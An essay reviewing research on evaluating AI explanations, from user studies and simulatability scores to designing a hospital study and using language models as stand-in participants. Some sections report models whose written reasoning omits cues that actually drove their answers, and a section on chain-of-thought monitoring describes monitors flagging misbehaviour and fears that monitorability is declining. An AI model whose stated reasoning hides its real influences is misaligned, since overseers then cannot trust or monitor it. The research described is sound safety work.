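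The image study by Nguyen and colleagues fits this account. Besides heatmaps, they tested explanations made up of three training photographs with the label the classifier had chosen. On everyday objects and animals, people judged 72.4% of the labels correctly when they saw only the classifier's confidence, and 76.1% with the photographs. On dog breeds, which most people know less well, the photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. A layperson can tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet by its colours, but can't tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog.

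The harm came mainly from dog pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown the three examples scored 82.9%, against 81.1% for the classifier alone. So the same explanation helped or hurt similar participants depending on the pictures.

The alien experiments couldn't detect such effects, because they deliberately excluded prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations should include information about the model's errors, for example that it is right 90% of the time when a certain word matters most. In interviews, the fraud analysts similarly asked how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions.

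### Is an explanation worth anything by itself?

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that explanations have no intrinsic value. A researcher can compare a model's output with the right answer, but there is usually no "right" explanation to compare with. They liken an explanation to a chart, which people judge by whether it helps them do something. They recommend giving everyone the same task and the same model, but showing the explanation to only half of them. They would measure trust only in long studies of real use, where people can base their trust on experience.

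Lage and colleagues defended the opposite starting point, because a test within one application rarely shows why an explanation failed. The fraud study, for example, produced a conclusion valuable to the shop but didn't show whether the analysts found the explanations too long, already knew what they contained, or couldn't connect them with fraud. An experiment that varies only the length of a rule can at least show the effect of length.

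The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. One of the uses that Davis and colleagues list is understanding how a model behaves, which a prediction task measures directly. For example, an auditor may need to know when a lender's system will refuse applicants. The dispute is over studies that measure prediction and then recommend using an explanation to make decisions.

Baer and colleagues accept that prediction scores need not carry over to decisions, but they call helping people predict the system a minimal requirement for an explanation. If an explanation can't do that in a simple setting where people have no other information, it is unlikely to help them in practice. The clear eight-fact model fits this view, but two other cases don't. One is the set of document highlights that beat the model's own explanations. The other is Fok and Weld's path through a maze, which lets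 people check an answer whether or not they can predict the AI. The requirement seems reasonable only for explanations meant to work by helping people understand the model.

### What the evidence rules out

Three large apartment experiments show that making a model easier to predict does not always make its mistakes easier to correct. The food study shows that equal prediction scores don't prove that two explanations will work equally well in use, at least when the prediction task has no baseline. Neither result shows that performance on prediction tasks is unrelated to performance in use.

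To measure how closely prediction and decision scores are related, researchers would need both scores for many explanations across many tasks. The food study compared two explanations, and the apartment experiments compared four presentations of a model. Comparisons this small can reveal a mismatch but can't show how common mismatches are.

Researchers still disagree about how to evaluate explanations in the meantime. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses prediction scores from a trained model to approximate how useful explanations are to people, citing an established correlation between such scores and human evaluations of usefulness. If those evaluations are ratings, the correlation is weak evidence that the explanations improve decisions, because the fraud analysts also gave higher ratings to explanations that didn't help them. *Quality Without Usefulness*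 (2026) instead has separate tests for predicting a model's behaviour, judging its past performance, learning from explanations and relying on the model selectively. Separate testing takes more work, but it avoids assuming that an explanation that passes one test will pass the others.

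## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

Most of the explanations tested so far came from a separate method that marked the important inputs or approximated the model with rules. A language model can write its own reasons in the same fluent prose as its answer. Those reasons can include facts that were not in the input and can support a wrong answer as well as a right one.

Suppose the bank replaces its three loan rules with a language model. The model refuses the applicant and gives this explanation: "An income of 24,000 is too low for this loan, and most borrowers at that level in this town have fallen behind on their repayments." The loan officer can check that a refusal follows from this sentence, as in any intrinsic task. But the officer needs the bank's records to check whether most such borrowers fell behind. Even if they did, something else may have caused the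 refusal.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of why an answer is correct from an explanation of how the model reached it. Many users don't make this distinction. When 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its responses as at least partly showing how it had arrived at the answer. Some got this impression from step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and others from lists of sources. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

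Models learn to explain from human writing, and people often explain things in ways that don't describe their own thinking. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example of someone who justifies 12 ÷ 4 = 3 by describing a pizza cut into 12 pieces for four people. The pizza helps the listener, but the speaker probably didn't think of one to get the answer. Three raters examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two of them found an explanation in 137 responses, and illustrative material such as examples in 86 of those. No two raters agreed that an explanation was misleading, so arguments for wrong answers may be rare in ordinary use, although the raters may have missed some errors.

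### When reading the text reveals a mistake about the world

Kim and colleagues asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. One model-written response was "yes", but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. A reader who knows nothing about South America can catch this factual error with an intrinsic check, by testing whether the answer follows from the explanation, as in the verification task from the alien experiments.

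This seems to conflict with a theorem by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), who proved that an explanation computed from a model can't help people spot the model's errors unless they already know something about the task. But their proof assumes that the output is the model's best guess. The response about Brazil violates that assumption, because its figures supported a better answer than the one the model gave.

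The same check fails when an explanation is consistent but false. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When told to explain why the claim was true, GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranks third. He ranks fifth, but a reader who didn't already know this would have to look it up.

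### Predicting the next answer from the last explanation

Simulation also has to change, because a written explanation usually contains the answer it explains. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead test whether the explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation led the reader to predict the model's answer correctly, even though its claim about birds is false.

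The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write a set of related questions.
3. A reader infers the model's answer to each one from the explanation, or marks the question as one the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The researchers put the related questions to the model and compare its answers with the reader's.

The main score is precision:

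precision = (inferences that match the model's answers) ÷ (questions for which the reader could infer an answer)

In one of their cases, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there as well, but GPT-4 said the opposite. Suppose the explanation settles six of ten related questions and leaves four open, such as one about the price of fish. If the reader predicts GPT-4's answers to five of the six correctly and is wrong only about pork belly, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

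An explanation could score well on precision if all the related questions were nearly the same, so a second score, generality, measures how much the questions differ. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of content words two questions share by the number of distinct content words across the two. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three words out of six, so their similarity and generality are both 0.5.

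On yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues regard this precision as low, but it is hard to interpret because nobody predicted the models' answers without seeing the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts might have predicted their answers almost as well without the explanations.

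People rated each explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing they found it, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision. Raters' scores had a correlation of 0.39 with one another, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do nothing to make them better guides to its behaviour.

The task isn't purely intrinsic either, because readers may use common sense. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader may infer that the model would answer "yes" for pigs, since pigs are omnivores. A model that didn't class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the explanation's precision would still fall. A low score can therefore result from a bad explanation or from a difference between the reader's background knowledge and the model's.

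### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

Later studies added the missing baseline of how well people predict a model's answers without an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

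Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question. A vivid but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction. Language models given the same kind of task improved much more, by 15 to 31 points on average, but their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Improvement in language models is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people.

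The largest recent study used only machine readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, and the two cases in a pair differed in only one or two facts, such as a patient's age. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

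normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If readers predict 80% of the answers without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. They also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

An explanation could help in this way without containing any special knowledge of the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This advantage appeared in all five families, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but it is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the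 replacements, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit came from reasons that a model from another family could supply.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same Vienna team, supports the same conclusion. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and another language model predicted their answers to further questions about the same passages. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering improved these predictions by 18 to 24 points, while reasons they gave afterwards added only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also helped predict the other two models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the others' by an average of 18.

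For example, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The reader could then predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. The note is mostly information about the passage, which any careful reader of the passage would already have.

Fluency itself added nothing. Putting the passage's most influential sentence into a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but having a language model rewrite the selected evidence as smooth prose improved them by only about 2 points.

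### Does written reasoning show what influenced the answer?

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports the best-known early test. The researchers planted a cue in the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer, then checked whether the explanations mentioned it. For example, every worked example in a prompt might have the answer "A". If the model then starts choosing "A" and justifies each choice with facts about the subject, its explanation has left out a real influence. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann's summary of the study, the cues affected the answers but never appeared in the explanations.

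That finding is still a useful warning, but it concerns models from 2023, and the test is becoming less informative. Mayne and colleagues point out that planted cues mislead newer models less often, so there are fewer failures to find. A model that ignores the cue passes whether or not its explanations are faithful. They quote Anthropic's 2025 statement, about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

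Their own test avoids this problem because even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. It also shows which individual explanations fail. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so a single pair doesn't prove that sex decided the matter. But the stated principle was a poor predictor of what the model would do, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

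When the task was to predict someone's income, such omissions made explanations most misleading about the effects of education and occupation. Sensitive characteristics (race, sex and age) made no difference to how often explanations misled. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to put the relevant considerations into words. The results were similar when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. However, the models had no obvious incentive to misreport, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold if models had one.

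### Fact-checking with a convincing guide

On extrinsic tasks, people use the explanation to decide what is true, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can badly mislead them. Si and colleagues gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. Each group of 16 participants received different help, and GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation supported the right verdict.

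| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Overall, people with explanations also did no better than the model, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time. No group saw the verdict without its reasons, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons.

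People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of such cases). For example, one claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The language model wrote that this was false, but also that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York.

Showing arguments for both verdicts reduced overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been right. They had to choose between two arguments, and the model could often write a convincing one for the false verdict. Adding an explanation to the passages did not help significantly either. People spent as long reading as they did with the passages alone, and they were less accurate when the explanation was wrong, although the study was too small to establish that difference.

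Newer models make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-3.5, but there is little sign that false arguments have become less persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the case against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative, though a later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs. The study shows how persuasive a model can be when told to argue for a falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often a model's ordinary explanations mislead people.

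### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues' main experiment, unlike Si and colleagues' study, included people who saw an answer with no reasons. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study and arranged for the AI to be right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both.

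The first two columns below show how often people answered correctly. The last two apply the joint accuracy formula to an AI that is right 50% of the time, as in the study, and to one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Joint accuracy, AI right 50% | Joint accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
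| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. By these figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves joint accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, but even then people accept more of its mistakes than they would with sources alone.

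Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. This may be because more careful participants clicked more, rather than because the sources helped. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models provide.

Contradictions also helped people answer correctly. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was wrong but consistent. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, the difference may partly be due to the questions they were about.

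Even so, people agreed with the AI in about 70% of the cases where its own explanation refuted its answer. Participants in the alien experiments knew they were supposed to look for this sort of contradiction, but here they were trying to answer a question, and nobody had told them to check. People may be able to do an intrinsic task and still not do it when it would help them.

### Puzzles and logic questions

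Explanations may work better when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this less directly, by comparing two kinds of reasoning. In one experiment, 100 students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answers. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or the AI's estimated probabilities made no significant difference.

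Another experiment gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. All four groups of 20 saw the AI's answers, six of which were right, and three of the groups also saw additional material.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
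| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Most explanations in earlier experiments led people to accept more right and wrong answers alike. Students with these explanations also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. No group worked without the AI, though, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

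Fok and Weld's account could explain the contrast with the visual puzzles. All the premises of a logic question are on the page, so a reader can test each step of the argument against them. A reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle into shapes and positions before using it. A fact-checker has a different problem, because the relevant facts are outside the text.

But the two experiments also used different AI models, and either the quality of the explanations or the type of task could have caused the difference. The result for logic questions is based on 20 people per group and only four wrong answers. The paper also reports exactly the same test result for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, which seems to be an error. The 24-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but the finding needs to be replicated.

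### A machine as the reader

Developers also use written reasoning to monitor models for safety. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. A second model, called a monitor, reads these steps and flags signs of misbehaviour. The task is extrinsic because the monitor needs information about what the first model was supposed to do and what counts as misbehaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to fully describe how the model works, as long as it contains the evidence the monitor needs.

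As with the self-driving car, a good test has to count both missed problems and false alarms. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's code for g-mean², a score that multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor flags by the share of good behaviour it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of the misbehaviour and 20% of the good behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it leaves no good behaviour alone.

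*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In its assessment, leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor has to catch rare cases, so faithfulness scores like those of Mayne and colleagues, which describe the average case, can't replace such tests.

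In a newer, less encouraging result, OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model as less monitorable than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a worry among AI researchers that changes in training methods or data, or continued scaling of AI systems, could weaken monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that this kind of monitoring will get harder over time and argues that there is currently no promising backup plan.

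In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn that three kinds of oversight may become harder: monitoring, auditing models before release, and investigating incidents afterwards. They draw partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities.

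## How should a study be designed, and can AI models replace the participants?

A safety driver, an auditor and a rejected loan applicant need different things from an explanation. A researcher who hasn't decided whose needs to test has too many measures to choose from. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems in 160 publications.

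*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on the seminar, recommends choosing measures according to what the user is trying to do. The table applies this advice to three purposes.

| Purpose | Intrinsic test | Extrinsic test |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with an AI's advice | Predict the AI's output for a new case, and say how sure it is | Make decisions, scored separately for right and wrong advice |
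| Auditing a model | Predict whether a change to the input would alter the output | Find a planted fault without knowing what to look for |
| Improving a model | Identify the input that led to a given output | Correct the model, then measure its accuracy on new data |

The purpose also determines which measures to leave out. Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance irrelevant to auditing, because an auditor isn't taking the system's advice. For model improvement, they want a comparison group that corrects the model without seeing explanations.

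### Which qualities matter for which purpose

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate how much 12 qualities of an explanation matter in different situations. For auditing, faithfulness averaged 4.66 out of 5 and completeness 4.28, but ease of understanding only 3.60. For decision support, completeness averaged only 3.34, and the highest-rated quality was showing how uncertain the AI is (4.31). Only the experts rated the qualities for model improvement, and they put faithfulness first (4.61), followed by stability (4.27), which means giving similar explanations for similar cases.

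The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between five applications, including lending and medical diagnosis. This suggests that the purpose matters more than the field, although each application had only about seven experts.

The ratings show a gap in the usual prediction task, because someone can predict an AI's output correctly without knowing whether the AI was nearly certain or almost undecided. That is what a person most needs to know when deciding whether to follow the AI. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people whether they think a prediction is uncertain, then checking whether they are right.

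They also propose using the ratings as weights in an overall score for an explanation method. That seems premature, because the ratings are a small group's opinions about imagined situations, and people often prefer explanations that don't help them. The ratings are more useful as a list of what to test.

### A hospital chooses between two displays

Stumpf and colleagues outline a study for a hospital with one free intensive care bed. A nurse must decide which of ten patients gets it, and an AI ranks them by urgency. The hospital is considering two ways to explain why patient A ranks above patient B. A counterfactual display shows what change to the records would put B first, such as a lower blood oxygen level. A contribution display shows how much each measurement counted towards putting A first.

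The hospital should first check the displays without nurses. If the contribution display shows that A's blood pressure determined the ranking, changing the blood pressure should change the ranking. If it doesn't, a user study of that display would mostly measure how well nurses cope with false information.

Next, in an intrinsic test, one group of nurses studies examples with the counterfactual display, another with the contribution display, and a third with only the rankings. Each nurse then sees new pairs of patients with the AI's ranking but no explanation, and judges whether a given change, such as a faster pulse, would reverse the ranking. The nurse also says how sure the AI seems to be.

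The seminar's plan includes an optional task in which nurses predict the AI's ranking while viewing the explanation. This would not work well here because both displays explain why A ranks above B, which reveals the answer.

The intrinsic test can show that a display confuses nurses and needs redesigning. To choose the better display, the hospital then has to test the decisions nurses make with each one, because the apartment study found that people can predict a model well and still fail to correct its mistakes.

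In the seminar's design for that test, each nurse first chooses a patient alone, then sees the AI's ranking and chooses again. One group sees the ranking with the counterfactual display, another with the contribution display, and a third sees only the ranking. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, because a much less accurate one might make nurses unrealistically suspicious.

The main measure is how often nurses choose the right patient, reported separately for when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The researchers also record the chosen patient's true rank by urgency, because admitting the second most urgent patient is a smaller mistake than admitting the tenth. To know the true ranking, they need cases with an agreed answer, which the seminar suggests taking from medical training.

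The participants should be nurses, because laypeople couldn't interpret the measurements. For a study of hiring software, by contrast, the seminar's attendees thought online volunteers could play job applicants but doubted that they could play hiring managers.

### How many participants?

The seminar leaves the number of nurses open. A common rule of thumb for comparing the averages of two groups is:

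people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The rule gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.5 requires 64 nurses per group, and detecting 0.2 requires 400. The average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was 0.09, which would require nearly 2,000 per group.

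Few hospitals could recruit that many. A hospital with 60 nurses per group can find out whether one display is much better than the other, but it shouldn't read a non-significant result as proof that they are equally good. It could also let every nurse use both displays, which removes differences between nurses from the comparison, but what a nurse learns from one display may affect how they use the other.

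The number of cases matters too. If each nurse makes 30 decisions, the AI is wrong in only six, which leaves few chances to observe whether nurses resist bad advice. Adding wrong advice would provide more data, but would also give nurses good reason to trust the AI less.

### How pay changes the result

Most participants in online experiments work for money, so their pay influences how carefully they check an AI's advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for when a purely self-interested person accepts the advice:

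*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(person) − *λ* ÷ (*γ* + *β*)

*P*(AI) and *P*(person) are the chances that each is right, *λ* is the cost of the person's effort, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time, earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If working out an answer feels like losing 1 penny, the threshold is 80% − 1/6, or about 63%. The participant will accept advice from an AI that is right 65% of the time, even though they would be right more often alone.

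Holstein and colleagues tested whether different pay schemes change this by having 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 photographs, and for each one they could accept the AI's answer or work it out themselves. People in all three groups could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

| | 6p per right answer | 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure |
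|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve it alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

No participant saw an explanation, but pay alone reduced acceptance by more than 30 percentage points. Some participants admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to "solve" the photograph only to collect the bonus. The last row overstates this behaviour because some of them must have reached the same answer honestly.

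The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the paper suggests. It reports the two-point range in overall accuracy as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of 5.04 for the targeted bonus. But the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally give a *t* of about 0.5. The weighting of participants may have caused the test to treat the sample as far larger than it was. The gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI could also be due to chance, for the same reason. The effects on acceptance are large enough that they would still be significant at the actual sample size.

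Papers rarely discuss how participants' pay might have affected the findings. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI, and only 12 did so. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining how the researchers had set the amount. The review recommends deciding what the pay is meant to encourage, setting a fair base rate, designing any bonus to fit that purpose, asking participants about it, and reporting any side effects.

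Kaur and colleagues advise against paying a bonus for appropriate reliance when the aim is to learn how people rely on an AI naturally, because the study would be paying for the behaviour it measures. The hospital could instead pay nurses for their time and add a small bonus for each right patient, however they chose. The terms should be the same for every group, because otherwise an effect of pay could be mistaken for an effect of the display.

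### Training a stand-in for one task

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine learning model to do the participant's task, a method they call SimEvals. The researcher creates many examples, each containing what a participant would see and the right answer, then trains the model on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this with each explanation shows which one contains the most useful information.

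For the hospital's intrinsic test, each example would contain two patients' records, the AI's ranking, a proposed change and one display's explanation. The right answer would be whether the change reverses the ranking. If the contribution display doesn't help the model standing in for nurses answer more accurately, it is unlikely to help nurses either.

A stand-in's success is weaker evidence, because it can use information that people can't. A SimEvals model would do very well on the alien experiments no matter how long the rules were, because SimEvals measures only whether the explanation contains the information, not how easily people can use it.

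Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried the method on predicting a model's output, judging whether raising one input would raise the output, and detecting faulty training data. When the AI stand-in did much better with one explanation than another, people did too. They warn that small differences in the stand-in's performance may not appear in people's, and recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test with people rather than to replace those tests.

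### Language models as participants

A general-purpose language model can act as a participant without special training. The researcher describes the study in a prompt and asks the model to respond as a person would. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) used 14 models this way, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, in adaptations of five published studies. Kenny also led the self-driving car study.

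The researchers mainly asked whether models ranked explanations in the same order as people. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

| Study | Participant's task | What the study compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Say how likely they are to see a recommended film | Five explanations and none | 0.76 |
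| Teaching | Learn a rule and apply it to new cases | Two explanations and none | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | AI advice with two explanations, and no AI | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Change a model's training data to make it more accurate | Three dashboards | 0.57 |
| Loan advice | Rate their willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 200 plans of varying cost | 0.51 |

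The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, with 0.31.

Unlike the other figures, the loan figure is the correlation between how little a plan would cost the applicant and how willing the model was to follow it, with no matching human ratings. The original study found a moderate relationship of this kind in people. A model with a correlation of 0.76 may therefore be less like people than one with 0.51, because its willingness may depend too consistently on cost.

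The tasks also differed from the originals. In the teaching study, people had learned about blood alcohol, but the models would probably have known the formula. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley therefore invented a rule with unnamed inputs and compared the models' ranking on it with people's ranking on the original task. They reconstructed the materials for the loan and film studies because they could not obtain the originals.

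### Why a ranking can survive when the averages don't

A model can be much more accurate than people and still rank two explanations correctly. Let *H* be people's average score with an explanation and *M* the model's, and let *e* be the difference, so that *M* = *H* + *e*. For explanations A and B, the model is certain to preserve people's order if:

|*e*(A) − *e*(B)| < |*H*(A) − *H*(B)|

A model ranks two displays in the same order as people do if its errors on them differ by less than people's scores do. Suppose nurses choose correctly 70% of the time with display A and 64% with display B, while a model scores 92% and 88%. The model overestimates the nurses' scores by 22 and 24 points. These errors are large, but they differ by only 2 points, which is less than the 6-point gap between the nurses' scores, so the model still ranks A above B.

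If the model instead scores 90% with A and 91% with B, its errors are 20 and 27 points, which differ by 7, and the order reverses. Failing the condition doesn't always reverse the order, because the errors may instead widen the lead of the display that people do better with.

The condition is hardest to meet when people's scores are close together. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none, so a model whose errors differ by more than about two points may get the order wrong. Across 26 comparisons in four of the studies, more models agreed with people when people's scores differed more (a correlation of 0.54). Most explanations make little difference to decisions, so the comparisons researchers usually need are those for which models are least dependable.

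### Ranking only three things

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. One of these rankings has a correlation of 1 with people's ranking, two have 0.5, two have −0.5 and one has −1. A model that ranked the conditions at random would match people's ranking one time in six and get a positive correlation half the time.

In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models produced exactly the same ranking as people, whereas random ranking would produce two or three matches on average. This is encouraging, but the eight matches are not independent, because the models learned from similar data and answered the same questions.

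A correlation of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the model identified the best explanation. The model may have swapped the second and third explanations, which may be harmless, or the first and second, which would lead a researcher to choose the wrong one.

The reported confidence intervals don't solve this problem. They reflect how much a model's ranking would vary with a different sample of its answers, but not the uncertainty in people's ranking. For example, the teaching interval for GPT-4o runs from 1.00 to 1.00, although some of the differences between people's scores may be due to chance. Collecting more answers from the models has the same limitation. With 100 answers, the models reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons in their own full results, which shows that their rankings were stable but not that people would agree with them.

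### When the model already knows the answer

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley also ran a second reliance task, identifying a person's profession from a short biography. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their scores. A model that is right 98% of the time alone can gain at most 2 points from an explanation, even if the same explanation would add 10 for people. The AI adviser was right only about 62.5% of the time, so its advice was more likely to mislead a strong model than to help it.

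The researchers left this task out of the main results because the scores were high, and published it separately. That is reasonable, but the 0.67 for reliance therefore excludes a known problem case. More capable models will probably reach this ceiling on more tasks, so the most capable model may not be the best substitute for a person.

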